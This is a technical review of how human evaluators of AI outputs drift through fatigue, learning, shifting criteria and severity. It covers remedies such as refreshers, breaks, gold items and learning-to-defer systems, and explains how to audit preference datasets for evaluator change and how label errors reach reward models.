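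They also estimate how quickly the scores go out of date. Their model treats the agent's reliability as a random walk, so uncertainty grows with every week since the last batch. Their forecasts imply roughly

variance after s weeks = 0.003 + 0.0074 × s

After five weeks, the standard deviation is 0.20, which equals the largest change seen around a software release. By then, the firm could no longer tell whether a change of that size had happened. The 95% interval for the five-week estimate runs from one week to 21. The estimate depends heavily on the late-May jump. Once the model allows for that jump and the three software releases, the remaining data are consistent with no movement.

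### Other changes that mislead

| Cause | How it misleads | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and fatigue cancel out | Accuracy looks flat within a session | Compare the first gold items of each session |
| Weak evaluators quit early | Average accuracy rises although nobody improves | Compare each person only with their own earlier work |
| The guidelines change | Everyone becomes stricter or more lenient at once | Apply the old and new versions to the same items |
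| The AI model changes | Unfamiliar mistakes look like a loss of skill | Mix in stored outputs from the old model |
| Reference labels drift | A steady evaluator appears to change, or a drifting group appears steady | Use labels from before the period, or items built to have a known answer |

Turnover can change a group's average accuracy substantially. Suppose half of 100 evaluators are 90% accurate and half are 70% accurate, for an average of 80%. If 30 of the weaker ones leave, the average rises to about 84%. New recruits can lower the average. In *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), a study of paraphrases in news interviews, people who joined later passed fewer quality checks and took longer during training. The researchers could not explain this, and recruited everyone at once in their later studies.

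A new guideline can change verdicts through its meaning or only through its wording. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) separates these effects in AI annotators by giving them a competing definition of a concept and also a paraphrase of the original. For every concept, the competing definition changed more labels on average than the paraphrase did. A team could test human evaluators the same way by adding a third group that sees the old guideline reworded.

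People also reinterpret guidelines that nobody has edited. The annotators in *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) were still finding new problems with the definitions weeks into the work, and new data raised further ones. A record of guideline versions won't capture these changes in interpretation. A vendor may also update an AI model without changing its name, so the team should store the old outputs, not just the model's name.

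Reference labels are the hardest to check because the same cause can make evaluators drift together. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that people began to see purple dots as blue when blue dots became rare, and innocuous requests as unethical when unethical ones became rare. This happened even when the researchers warned people about the effect and paid them to resist it. If evaluators react to better AI outputs the same way, they might keep rejecting 10% of answers while the true share of bad ones halves.

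The mammogram readers moved in the opposite direction as they worked through mostly healthy cases. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that in most research on visual search, people are also less willing to report an ambiguous item when targets are rare. An analyst therefore can't assume whether rare faults will make evaluators more or less willing to report ambiguous work.

Majority votes can fail to remove such a shared shift, because when most people are wrong about an item, adding more voters makes the wrong answer more likely to win. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed 51.1% of targets when a tenth of the items were targets, and collecting more judgements per item did not reduce the misses.

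### When a changed judgement is not a mistake

An evaluator who judges the same item differently the second time may have been wrong the first time. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in moral judgements. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in up to five sessions of 60 choices. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

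Depending on the pair, about 6% to 20% of these participants' answers differed from their usual choice. Answers were least stable for pairs with many trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a model to each person's choices in each session to see how much weight they gave to features such as the years of life a transplant would add or the time already spent on the waiting list. The most consistent participants came to rely on fewer features over the sessions.

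Keswani and colleagues offer two interpretations. People may have simplified their choices out of mental fatigue, in which case developers should ignore the change. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers are the better guide. Rest between sessions should have reversed ordinary fatigue, but boredom with the task could have carried over. The choices alone aren't enough to tell which interpretation is right, and the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

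An evaluator's criteria can change within minutes. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine developers grade the output of a language model that extracted names and other entities from tweets. The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading helped them work out those criteria. The researchers call this criteria drift.

Some developers added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two at first failed any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but later accepted outputs in which most entities were proper nouns. One of the two also said twice that they had given a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades. Such a grade would score well on a consistency check, even though it no longer reflected what the developer thought.

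Some of the nine participants stopped after about ten grades, so the study may have captured only an initial period of adjustment. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would end the drift, because the criteria adapted to whatever outputs appeared. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the same concern, that people may just be reacting to the particular outputs in front of them. An experiment could show two groups different outputs first and then give both the same set. If the groups' criteria converge, they are probably discovering something about the task, and if not, the criteria depend on what each group happened to see.

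Later judgements can also be more cautious without reversing earlier ones. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* compares people's earlier and later descriptions of the consequences of attempts at social influence. The later description was more tentative in 335 cases and more definite in 74. The researchers see this as a possible sign of growing competence, though people may also have become less sure of themselves.

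### Keep the first standard, or re-rate

The main argument for holding evaluators to their first standard is that scores from January and June can show progress only if they mean the same thing. A fixed standard also guards against gradual leniency. An evaluator who has approved 200 harmless actions has learned nothing new about what counts as harm, so a more relaxed threshold is an error even if they sincerely believe in it.

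The argument for using the later standard is that evaluators set the first one before they had seen the outputs. Shankar and colleagues compare evaluators with teachers, who update a marking scheme as they discover common errors and then regrade the earlier work. On this view, keeping the first standard preserves mistakes that the evaluators now recognise.

Re-rating everything is expensive and often unnecessary. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) proposes that when a definition changes, software should relabel the records for which the new rule gives a definite answer, and people should judge a selection of the ambiguous ones. If only overall strictness has changed, link items can provide a correction without any relabelling. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much weight their researchers gave to qualities such as originality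 and clarity, so such a correction may have been enough in their study.

Both views rule out judging early items by the old standard and later items by the new one, which is what happens if nobody intervenes. Either standard works for comparing two periods if evaluators apply it to both.

When an evaluator has judged the same items twice and reached different verdicts, a team can test why by showing them both verdicts after a rest, without saying which came first, and asking them to choose. If they choose the later verdict only about half the time, the change was probably noise. If they usually choose it, they may have refined their standard, but someone who has slowly become lenient would choose it too. The team should therefore also ask the evaluator to state the new rule, and check whether colleagues who apply it reach the same verdicts. In safety work, an unexplained shift towards approval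 should not replace the first standard.

### Predict forwards, then shuffle

A dynamic model should predict judgements it wasn't fitted to. The test is to fit it to all the data up to one session, predict the next, then repeat one session later. The predictions must not use estimates revised by a backward pass, because those already contain information from later judgements. For comparison, a static model with a severity or accuracy for each evaluator and a difficulty for each item should be fitted to the same data and used to predict the same sessions.

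The score for each prediction is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what the evaluator actually did. For the evaluator whose accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, a model that still predicts 90% accuracy after the fall scores −0.98 per judgement on average, while one that predicts 60% scores −0.67. Over 20 judgements, this difference makes the answers about 500 times more probable under the second model. A real dynamic model will gain less, because its estimates take time to adjust to the fall, and for a steady evaluator it will usually score slightly worse than the static model.

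Keswani and colleagues ran part of this test by training a model on one session and predicting the later ones. In three of four comparisons, errors for the least stable participants grew with the number of choices since training. Their preferences may have changed, or they may have answered more carelessly in later sessions. Training a model on the last session and predicting the earlier ones would help to separate these explanations. The model should do worst on the first session if preferences changed, but better on the early sessions than on the late ones if participants became more careless.

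The second test is to shuffle each evaluator's judgements into a random order, keeping every verdict with its item, and refit the model. Any trend over time in the shuffled data should be due to chance. An analyst can repeat this 199 times and count how often the shuffled data produce a trend at least as large as the original one. If this happens 12 times, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 0.065.

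Shuffling also helps identify measures that rise regardless of how people behave. Keswani and colleagues track "model shift", a running total of the squared changes in a person's weights from one session to the next. In the least stable group, it rose strongly over the sessions, with a correlation of 0.74. But a running total of squares cannot fall, so it would also rise after shuffling. The rise would be evidence of changing preferences only if it were larger than the rise in the shuffled data.

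For the CIFAR-10H photo labels, shuffling each annotator's own record would replace the invented mix of accuracies used earlier. For example, if someone made 20 errors in 200 images, their accuracy would fall by more than ten points in about 0.4% of shuffles. Adding up these probabilities for all 2,571 annotators gives the number of large falls to expect by chance, which can be compared with the 18 that Mou and colleagues found.

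How an analyst shuffles determines which change the test can detect. Shuffling within each session removes fatigue but keeps lasting differences between sessions, so it tests for fatigue. To test for a lasting trend, the analyst can instead shuffle the order of whole sessions, which keeps the decline within each one.

Both kinds of shuffle assume that difficulty doesn't depend on position, because shuffling would also scatter a run of hard items at the end. Neither shuffling nor forward prediction can determine the constant k. An evaluator who becomes stricter and outputs that get worse both produce a trend that predicts later verdicts and disappears after shuffling, so the analyst still needs re-rated items to tell them apart.

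## Deciding when to retrain, rest or reroute

Once a team has ruled out changes in the work itself, it can respond to changes in evaluators by retraining them, giving them a break, correcting for their severity, changing what they see on screen, or sending items elsewhere. Each option has drawbacks and helps with only some kinds of change.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Remedy | If the team misreads the cause |
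|---|---|---|
| Missing skill | Feedback on gold items | Mistaken for fatigue: the evaluator takes a break and then makes the same mistakes |
| Fatigue | Rest or shorter sessions | Mistaken for missing skill: training makes a long session longer |
| Shifted severity | Recalibration | Mistaken for missing skill: feedback on missed faults may make the evaluator too strict |
| Anchoring on AI suggestions | Hidden or delayed suggestions | Mistaken for fatigue: the suggestions are still there after the break |

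The severity mistake is easy to miss because it can look like success. The neutral evaluator in the earlier signal detection example approves 84% of good outputs and 16% of bad ones. A refresher that contains only faults people overlook might turn them into the strict evaluator, who approves 50% of good outputs and 2% of bad ones. Their accuracy on flawed gold items would rise from 84% to 98%, but they would reject half of all good outputs and be no better at telling good from bad.

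Software can sometimes handle recalibration without the evaluator doing anything. An approval from the strict evaluator multiplies the odds that an output is good by more than 20, while one from the lenient evaluator, who approves 98% of good outputs and 50% of bad ones, roughly doubles them. Software that combines several verdicts can apply these factors itself. If a single approval lets an agent act immediately, the software has no other verdicts to combine it with, so the evaluator needs to see reference items from both sides of the line between good and bad outputs.

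Hiding suggestions also has a drawback, since the AI is often right. The translators who saw AI error marks found more of the planted errors than unaided translators did. A team should therefore hide suggestions mainly from evaluators who follow wrong ones about as readily as right ones, or show suggestions only after the evaluator has given a first verdict.

Flagged evaluators will tend to improve whatever the team does. Suppose evaluators with a steady accuracy of 80% each judge 20 gold items, and the team retrains anyone who gets 13 or fewer right. About 9% of them will score that low by chance, with an average of 62%. On the next 20 items they will average 80% again, so a refresher with no effect would appear to add 18 points. To measure the real effect, the team can give the remedy to a random half of the flagged evaluators first and compare the two halves.

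### When a refresher pays for itself

An evaluator at 80% accuracy with 500 items left will produce 400 correct labels. A refresher that takes the place of 20 of those items and lifts accuracy to 85% yields 480 × 0.85 = 408. The break-even gain is

0.80 × 20 / 480 = 0.033, or 3.3 points.

The same refresher would have to add 20 points to be worthwhile with only 100 items left, but less than one point with 2,000 left. A five-point gain is worthwhile only if more than 340 items remain.

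The gain also depends on identifying the cause correctly. If the refresher adds five points when skill is missing and nothing otherwise, the team needs to be at least two-thirds sure that skill is missing to justify it. The team can rarely be this sure from one evaluator's record, because detecting a five-point change takes about 900 gold items in each period. The average effect across many evaluators gives a better estimate.

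This calculation treats a wrong label as no worse than a missing one. Bragg, Mausam and Weld (2016), in *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers*, instead give one point for a correct label and deduct a penalty for a wrong one. They set the penalty so that labels have positive value only above a chosen accuracy. If that accuracy is 75%, the penalty is three points. The evaluator's 500 labels are then worth 100 points without the refresher and 192 with it, and the break-even gain in accuracy falls to 0.2 percentage points. Where wrong labels do real damage, almost any refresher that improves accuracy is therefore worth the time it takes.

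The same reasoning applies to rest. Suppose an evaluator judges 30 items an hour, and their accuracy starts at 90% and falls by 12 points an hour. In two hours without a break, they produce on average 46.8 correct labels and 13.2 wrong ones. If they take a ten-minute break in the middle of the same two hours and it restores them fully, they produce 46.5 correct labels and 8.5 wrong ones. The break prevents about a third of the mistakes and loses almost no correct labels. For someone whose accuracy hardly falls, like the mammography readers, a break would mostly take up time.

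### Visible gold items

A visible gold item looks like any other until the evaluator submits an answer, and then shows the correct one. It therefore both measures accuracy and trains the evaluator. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann et al., 2021) tested such items on a task in which crowd workers drew a box around every face in 140 photographs, each with 1 to 14 faces. The score for each face is the area where the worker's box and the true box overlap, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. A missed face scores zero.

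| Practice | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 73.7 |
| Several workers improve the same image in turn | 55.6 |
| Low base pay, with a bonus per correct face afterwards | 59.5 |
| Images split into parts with at most three faces, chosen from the answer key | 67.5 |
| The same, with faces first marked by workers | 71.7 |
| Pay set in advance by number of faces | 69.1 |
| Visible gold, one item for every four others | 75.5 |
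| Visible gold with extra tests, bonuses and blocking | 79.3 |

All but one of the practices without visible gold did significantly worse than the ordinary task. The exception was splitting images that workers had marked, which made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that workers were unwilling to rely on a promised bonus, and that some who worked in turn declared images finished too early.

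The best version raised the score by 5.6 points, a relative gain of just over 7%. It showed workers their running accuracy and paid bonuses for good work. It gave workers another gold item after they failed one, and blocked those who failed three in a row and had a low average. Gold items came often at first and less often later, so a worker who completed 100 images would see 11 gold items instead of 20.

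Quality stayed steady when gold items appeared regularly, but when they all came at the start, it declined as people completed more images, just as it did in the ordinary task.

But learning explains only part of the gain. Many workers left once the tests began, and the best version also blocked weak ones, so the remaining workers may have been better to begin with. Most of the improvement over basic visible gold came on the images with the most faces. Drawing a box around a tenth face takes no more skill than drawing one around the first, so that part of the improvement probably came from workers taking more care.

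*Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify* (2014) provides cleaner evidence of learning by comparing taught and untaught crowd workers on new images, with no feedback during the test. Teaching improved accuracy, but the test came immediately afterward and had only 10 to 16 images, so it doesn't show how long the gain lasts.

### Acting on a few gold items

Bragg and colleagues built a controller that chooses after each answer whether to test a worker again, assign real work or dismiss them. It assumes that a worker is skilled or unskilled, and that anyone may lapse into guessing at any point and never recover. If nobody ever lapsed, it would be best to do all the testing at the start. With a small risk of lapses, the controller tested new workers first, then made about one item in six a gold item, and tested further after a mistake.

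On real answers from a task of matching phrases to Wikipedia entries, its labels were 90.8% accurate, compared with 87.5% for a fixed test at the start and 79.8% with no tests. Under the researchers' scoring rule, it earned more than twice as many points as the fixed test. However, this dataset doesn't record the order of the answers, so Bragg and colleagues shuffled them and set the risk of lapses to zero. The result therefore shows the value of testing some people more than others, but not the value of detecting decline.

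They also warn that a controller may dismiss skilled workers while it is still learning. Simple rules dismiss skilled workers too. Suppose a team gives everyone four gold items and dismisses anyone who gets two or more wrong. It will dismiss 5% of evaluators who are 90% accurate and keep 48% of those who are 60% accurate. If it repeats the test every 20 items and judges each set of four separately, it will dismiss 42% of the 90% accurate evaluators within 200 items. The team should therefore give low scorers more gold items before deciding whether to dismiss them.

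### Learning to defer

Rerouting is an alternative to changing the evaluator. In learning to defer, a system either answers each item itself or passes it to a person. The best rule is to pass an item on when the person is at least as likely to be right as the system.

In the standard version, a classifier has one output for each label and an extra one for "defer". Training minimises

−log p(true label) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log p(defer)

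If α is the person's chance of being right on an item, the minimum is at p(defer) = α/(1 + α), and each label's output is its true probability divided by (1 + α). If the most likely label has a true probability of 0.8 and α = 0.9, the outputs are 0.47 for deferring and 0.42 for that label, so the system defers. If α = 0.6 instead, the outputs are 0.38 and 0.50, so the system answers by itself.

A static system uses one value of α, the evaluator's accuracy, for the whole session. For the evaluator who falls from 90% to 60% halfway through, that value would be 75%. On items where the system is 80% sure of its own label, it would therefore never defer, and it would be right 80% of the time. A system that knew about the fall would defer in the first half only and be right 85% of the time. Tracking helps only when the evaluator's accuracy crosses the system's. If the system were 95% sure of its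 label, it should never defer to this evaluator, whose accuracy is at most 90%.

### A recurrent network that follows the person

Mou and colleagues propose estimating the person's current reliability from their history. One network converts each item into a list of features. A recurrent network then uses those features, and whether the person's last checked answer was right, to update a running summary from which it calculates the deferral score. The training data record whether the person was right on every item. In use, this information is available only for deferred items, so the network reuses the last known result for the others.

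The researchers compared this method with a static one and with a simpler one that has a separate deferral rule for each position in the sequence but no information about the person's answers. The tasks were labelling photographs, finding 14 kinds of abnormality in chest X-rays, and classifying tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither. The X-ray figures are AUCs.

| Task and simulated expert | Static | Rule per position | Recurrent network |
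|---|---|---|---|
| Photos: accuracy collapses late | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Photos: brief lapse | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| Photos: mild decline, partial recovery | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| X-rays: general work | 0.792 | 0.837 | 0.836 |
| X-rays: emergency department | 0.774 | 0.807 | 0.806 |
| Tweets: steady decline | 90.7% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Tweets: warm-up, then fatigue | 91.1% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
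| Tweets: improvement with practice | 93.0% | 93.4% | 93.9% |

Both time-aware methods beat the static one in every case, but the experts in this table are simulated, with answers that software generated from accuracy curves. Only the photo curves came from individual people, three of the CIFAR-10H annotators. For the X-rays, the researchers took the shape of the decline from a study of radiologists' reports and first scaled it to a realistic accuracy range of 69.5% to 88.5%. Drift within that range was too small to change any deferral decisions over the week, so they amplified it until accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. The X-ray gains therefore come from exaggerated drift, and the discarded realistic version is the better guide to what a hospital could expect.

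The person's recent answers contributed little. On the photos, withholding them lowered accuracy by 0.36 points for the expert who collapses late and by less than 0.05 for the other two. For the first expert, results still added 0.15 points when they arrived only every ten items, 0.27 when 30% of them were wrong, and 0.25 when three-quarters were missing. The method is robust to poor feedback mainly because feedback adds little to it. Most of the gain comes from advance knowledge of when this expert's accuracy will fall.

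Feedback helped more when the expert's accuracy departed from the training curve. When accuracy unexpectedly dropped 15 points for five items, feedback added between 0.20 and 0.58 points. The recurrent network's lead over the static method still shrank, from 0.9 points to 0.15 for the expert with the mildest decline. When that expert's accuracy was ten points lower than expected on items beyond the last position in the training data, the network did 1.6 points worse than the static method.

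Mou and colleagues also replayed the three annotators' real answers, 200 from each, and found gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, the last not statistically significant. This shows that the method works on real patterns of difficulty, but because the training curves came from the same 200 answers, it doesn't show that the method can predict a new session. Someone whose attention lapses around the hundredth image one day has no particular reason to lapse there the next, although a daily pattern, such as a decline before lunch, is more likely to recur.

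### Accuracy as a function of workload

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, make accuracy depend on how many items the person has judged so far. Their method, FALCON, assumes that accuracy first rises to a peak as the person warms up, and then falls along an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + exp(k × (items judged − midpoint)))

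In one of the paper's examples, peak accuracy is 100%, the floor is 70% and k is 0.1. For a session of 200 items, the midpoint of the decline is at 75 items. The person is then 98% accurate after 50 items, 85% after 75 and 72% after 100.

Only items sent to the person add to their workload, so each one makes sending later items less useful. A system that plans only one item ahead may use the person's best hour on cases it could almost have handled itself. FALCON uses reinforcement learning to plan the whole session. Its reward is one point for each correct final answer, minus a penalty if the person's share of the items falls outside a set range.

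The researchers tested FALCON on four image datasets and compared it with four static methods. On the dataset with 100 kinds of object, they also varied how fast the person tired. The scores below are accuracies averaged over all possible divisions of the work between person and AI. They trained every method for the fatigue level at which it was tested.

| Simulated fatigue | Best static method | FALCON |
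|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays above 80% | 78.8 | 79.6 |
| Normal | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| Rapid | 67.4 | 72.4 |

The advantage grows from 0.8 to 5.0 points as fatigue worsens. In the rapid case, accuracy falls from above 90% to below 50% within 80 items, far more than most of the field studies found. All the experts were simulated here too, even in a test that used a fatigue curve from mammography readers. On that curve, the detection rate falls from 78% to 66% over 100 cases, a 15% relative loss. The Norwegian radiologists' rate of detected cancers fell by only 10%, over nearly twice as many cases.

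FALCON also assumes that nobody recovers within a session, so it treats someone returning from lunch as being as tired as when they left. Since it tracks workload instead of results, it also can't detect when a particular person isn't tiring. Adding a term for time since the last break would address the first problem, and including a few gold items would address the second.

### People the system no longer consults

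As with the particle filter, a system that stops consulting a tired evaluator may never detect that they have recovered. Mou and colleagues likewise suggest deferring occasionally just to gather feedback. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Duy, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its method, which usually takes the option that looks best but chooses at random on a small share of items, γ. With two possible labels and three available people there are five options, so a γ of 0.1 gives each person at least 2% of the items, or about 10 of the next 500. Ten items are enough to suggest that a person's accuracy has recovered from 60% to 90%, but not from 75% to 85%.

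Random choices also send some real items to people who are likely to get them wrong. Gold items avoid this because no real decision depends on the evaluator's answer.

Another approach is to learn about one person from the others. In *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026), each consultation also updates the estimates for experts the system did not consult, in proportion to how closely their past results moved with those of the consulted expert. Observing one expert removes 81% of the uncertainty about another if their results have a correlation of 0.9, but only 25% if the correlation is 0.5. The experts here are forecasts of numbers such as demand. For human evaluators, the approach may work for a change that affects everyone, such as a new guideline, but one person's afternoon slump provides little information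 about a colleague who works mornings.

Rerouting also changes which items a person sees. Suppose an evaluator is right on 95% of easy items and 75% of hard ones, so their accuracy on an even mix is 85%. If the system starts handling the easy items automatically, their accuracy drops to 75%, although their judgement hasn't changed. A system that treated this drop as fatigue would send them even fewer items. The simulated experts above could not reveal this problem, because their accuracy didn't depend on the item. A tracker for real people needs a measure of difficulty or randomly assigned gold items. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) describes a related loop, in which a mistake about how to use an expert's answer affects both the current prediction and which experts the system consults later.

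### Penalties for a bad schedule

The records that make rerouting possible also let managers rank people. Suppose two evaluators both follow the fatigue pattern from the rest calculation, starting at 90% and losing 12 points an hour. One has a break halfway through each two-hour shift and averages 84.5%. The other works straight through and averages 78%. Bragg and colleagues report that CrowdFlower, a large crowdsourcing platform, set its default minimum accuracy at 80%. Under that rule, the second evaluator would lose the work because of the schedule they were given.

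A fair comparison of evaluators uses gold items from the same point in a session, such as the first 20 minutes after a break, and adjusts for difficulty. If everyone's accuracy falls on the late shift, the team should change the shift. Mou and colleagues recommend restricting records of correctness to the deferral decision, so that nobody can use them to monitor individual workers.

They also warn that a system takes over more cases when it rates the person as less reliable, which reduces human oversight if the system itself is wrong. People should therefore be able to override it. In safety work, the system whose outputs need checking should not decide when the checker is too tired. It is safer to send the item to a second evaluator who has just had a break.

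## Auditing stored feedback data for evaluator change

Most feedback data reaches the people who train on it after the evaluators have finished, when it is too late to give them breaks or refreshers. An audit can still find stretches of work in which an evaluator's judgement changed and measure how much those stretches affect a model trained on the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists annotator drift among the common errors in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. The auditor checks which fields are still available, plots the labels by position in the session, and fits static and dynamic models. The auditor then corrects or drops suspect stretches and retrains the reward model to see what changes.

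### Check which fields survive

The most important field is an evaluator code that stays the same throughout the project. Without one, an auditor can see only whether the group's labels changed. With codes but no times or positions, the auditor can fit a static reliability model but can't look for change. With times, the auditor can also rebuild sessions, for example by using the English mammogram study's 20-minute rule for breaks.

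The data should also include the labels that the collector rejected. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) filtered out outlying labels and kept the three on each task that agreed most closely. This filter is most likely to remove labels from an evaluator who tires and starts to disagree with colleagues. If five evaluators each choose between two options, at least three always match, so this rule would produce perfect agreement even if everyone chose at random. HelpSteer3 records how strongly each evaluator preferred an answer, so some disagreement remains, but the published labels still make the evaluators look steadier than they were.

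### What public datasets allow

Few public preference datasets include both evaluator IDs and timestamps. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes PRISM, in which people chatted with language models and scored the replies. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a set of comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries. In *Rushes*, Xu, Leandro and colleagues recorded 8,167 players' choices in AI-generated stories. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked evaluators' mouse movements as they read pairs of answers. OpenAI has released 800,000 labels on the individual steps of AI-written maths solutions. These labels are for correctness rather than preference, but they have the most complete log.

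| Dataset | Time or order | Judgements per person | What an auditor can check | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Timestamps and turn numbers | Mostly 6 to 144 scores | Whether a person's scale shifts between conversations | People wrote their own prompts, so few items link them |
| Community Alignment | Two collection waves in 2025 | Median of 67 comparisons | Differences between spring and autumn | Everyone judged set prompts first and their own prompts later |
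| Rushes | Order of choices | Average of 5 choices | Changing taste among the most active players | Each choice alters the story that follows |
| Mouse-tracking data | Reading behaviour within each pair | 10 pairs | Whether skimming goes with disagreement | Too short to show fatigue |
| Maths steps | Submission time and time spent | Varies | Accuracy and speed over the project | OpenAI used a model to choose later items, so difficulty may have changed |

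The maths data also include labels identifying quality-control solutions that every evaluator in a round received. Because a step in a proof or calculation is either right or wrong, an auditor can have experts determine which steps in these solutions are correct, then use the solutions as gold items.

PRISM contains 44 known accidental repeats, in which one person scored identical replies to the same prompt. The scores differed by a median of 1 point out of 100 and an average of 5.8, compared with an average range of 35.4 when different people scored the same exchange. In nearly every case, however, the identical replies answered a single message, so the person scored them together. The small differences show that people can place a slider precisely, which is weaker evidence of stable judgement than similar scores given an hour apart would be.

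Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found much larger differences in the same dataset. They identified 44 cases in which a person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and they interpret these as instability over time. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. But the 15-point threshold selects only the largest differences, and some of the scores may not have been given at different times. After the first message, PRISM draws the competing replies from a single model, which can produce the same text twice (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). Several of the 44 cases are clearly later messages, such as a user thanking the model for its advice. PRISM's turn numbers could show in how many cases the identical replies appeared on screen together.

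### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders mostly cannot audit companies' own data in this way. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Vendors' default contracts often forbid buyers from publishing the data they buy.

Outsiders can't tell how long evaluators worked, when the guidelines changed, who quit, or which batches of labels the buyer threw away. They can't infer this from the finished model either, because a habit such as excessive agreement could come from tired evaluators, other training data or a deliberate choice. A company could still run the audit itself and publish the results without releasing the labels.

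### Plot the labels by session position

The auditor numbers each person's judgements from the start of each session and plots four measures against that number: agreement with colleagues on shared items, label balance, run length and response time. The auditor should plot each measure as a difference from that person's own average, because only people who work long sessions appear on the right-hand side of the plot, and their averages may differ from everyone else's.

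Response time falls in almost every study, so a fall alone is weak evidence that an evaluator's judgement has changed. Runs of identical labels may grow longer only because the label balance has changed.

Comparison data offer a better check on attention if the software randomly chose which answer to show on the left. An attentive evaluator should then choose each side about half the time. If evaluators pick the left answer without reading in a share u of choices, the left answer wins 50% + u/2 of the time. A rise from 50% to 58% late in the session would mean that about 16% of choices ignored the content. It takes about 1,000 late choices to measure the left share to within three points. A slight preference for the left answer on close calls could also produce 58%, so the auditor should check whether the excess appears on easy pairs too. PRISM can't support this check because it lists the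 replies within a turn in random order and doesn't record where they appeared on screen.

### Fit a static model, then a dynamic one

For comparisons, a simple static model gives each evaluator one number, β, for how closely their choices follow the difference in reward:

P(evaluator prefers A) = σ(β × (r_A − r_B))

The dynamic version lets β change with session position. If A scores two points higher than B and β falls from 1 to 0.5, the chance of choosing A falls from 88% to 73%. The rewards should come from a model trained on other people's labels, because a model trained on the evaluator's own mistakes will partly reproduce them. A falling β can also mean that the evaluator's taste has moved away from the other labellers'. The forward-prediction test shows whether the extra flexibility is worthwhile.

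For ratings, Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, provides a strong static baseline. The method assumes that each person converts the reward model's score into a rating in their own way:

rating = slope × reward + offset

A mixed-effects model estimates a slope and an offset for each person, then pulls both towards the group average. The weight on the person's own estimate is τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the true variance between people and V is the sampling variance of that person's estimate. Suppose offsets vary between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, and single ratings vary around each person's line with a standard deviation of 23. Someone whose ratings average 20 points above the group's gets an estimated offset of about 14 points after five ratings and 18 after twenty.

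Raj tested this on 1,394 PRISM participants. The errors below are root mean squares for ratings that the calibration had not seen.

| Calibration | Error in points | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One line for everybody | 25.52 | |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Separate lines, pulled towards the average | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Most of the gain comes from knowing how high each person tends to score. Personal offsets alone reduce the error by 7.46%, and personal slopes alone by 0.74%. The correction makes predictions worse for 28.1% of people, and Raj warns that pulling estimates towards the average may disadvantage people with unusual scales the most.

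Raj also fitted the calibration to each person's earlier ratings and tested it on the last fifth, and the error still fell by 7.55%. If people's scales had shifted a lot, a calibration based on early ratings should have done much worse on late ones, so this is good evidence that their scales were stable over the short time that PRISM participants worked. A dynamic correction has to beat the static one on this kind of split.

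Correcting for severity or slope does little for comparisons, because severity doesn't affect them and a positive slope keeps any two answers in the same order. Raj's model ordered 68.3% of pairs correctly with or without personal calibration. Drift in severity matters more when a team builds pairs from ratings given at different times, since an answer can then lose just because the evaluator was stricter when rating it.

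### How label errors reach the reward model

Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and evaluators record the opposite of their preference on a share e of items. The share of labels that favour A is then 0.8 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × e.

| Flip rate | Labels favouring A | Log-odds | Labels needed to identify A as the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 1× |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 1.9× |
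| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 9× |

A reward model that fits these labels learns the log-odds as the difference in reward. Random flips shrink that difference but leave A with the higher reward, so the model will still learn the right order from enough labels. Collecting more labels does not remove the shrinkage.

Shrinkage does the most harm when it is uneven. If evaluators have a 10% flip rate when judging essays in the morning and a 30% flip rate when judging code in the afternoon, equally strong preferences produce a reward difference of 1.05 for essays and 0.49 for code. The next stage of training would put less pressure on the language model to write good code, even though people care about both equally.

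A shared shift in one direction is worse because it can reverse which answer the labels favour. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider a case where a fifth of labels come from evaluators whose condition moves their choices 15 percentage points towards one kind of answer, which moves the overall share by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points. If 52% of people prefer A and the shift favours B, only 49% of labels favour A, and collecting more labels increases the reward model's confidence in the wrong answer.

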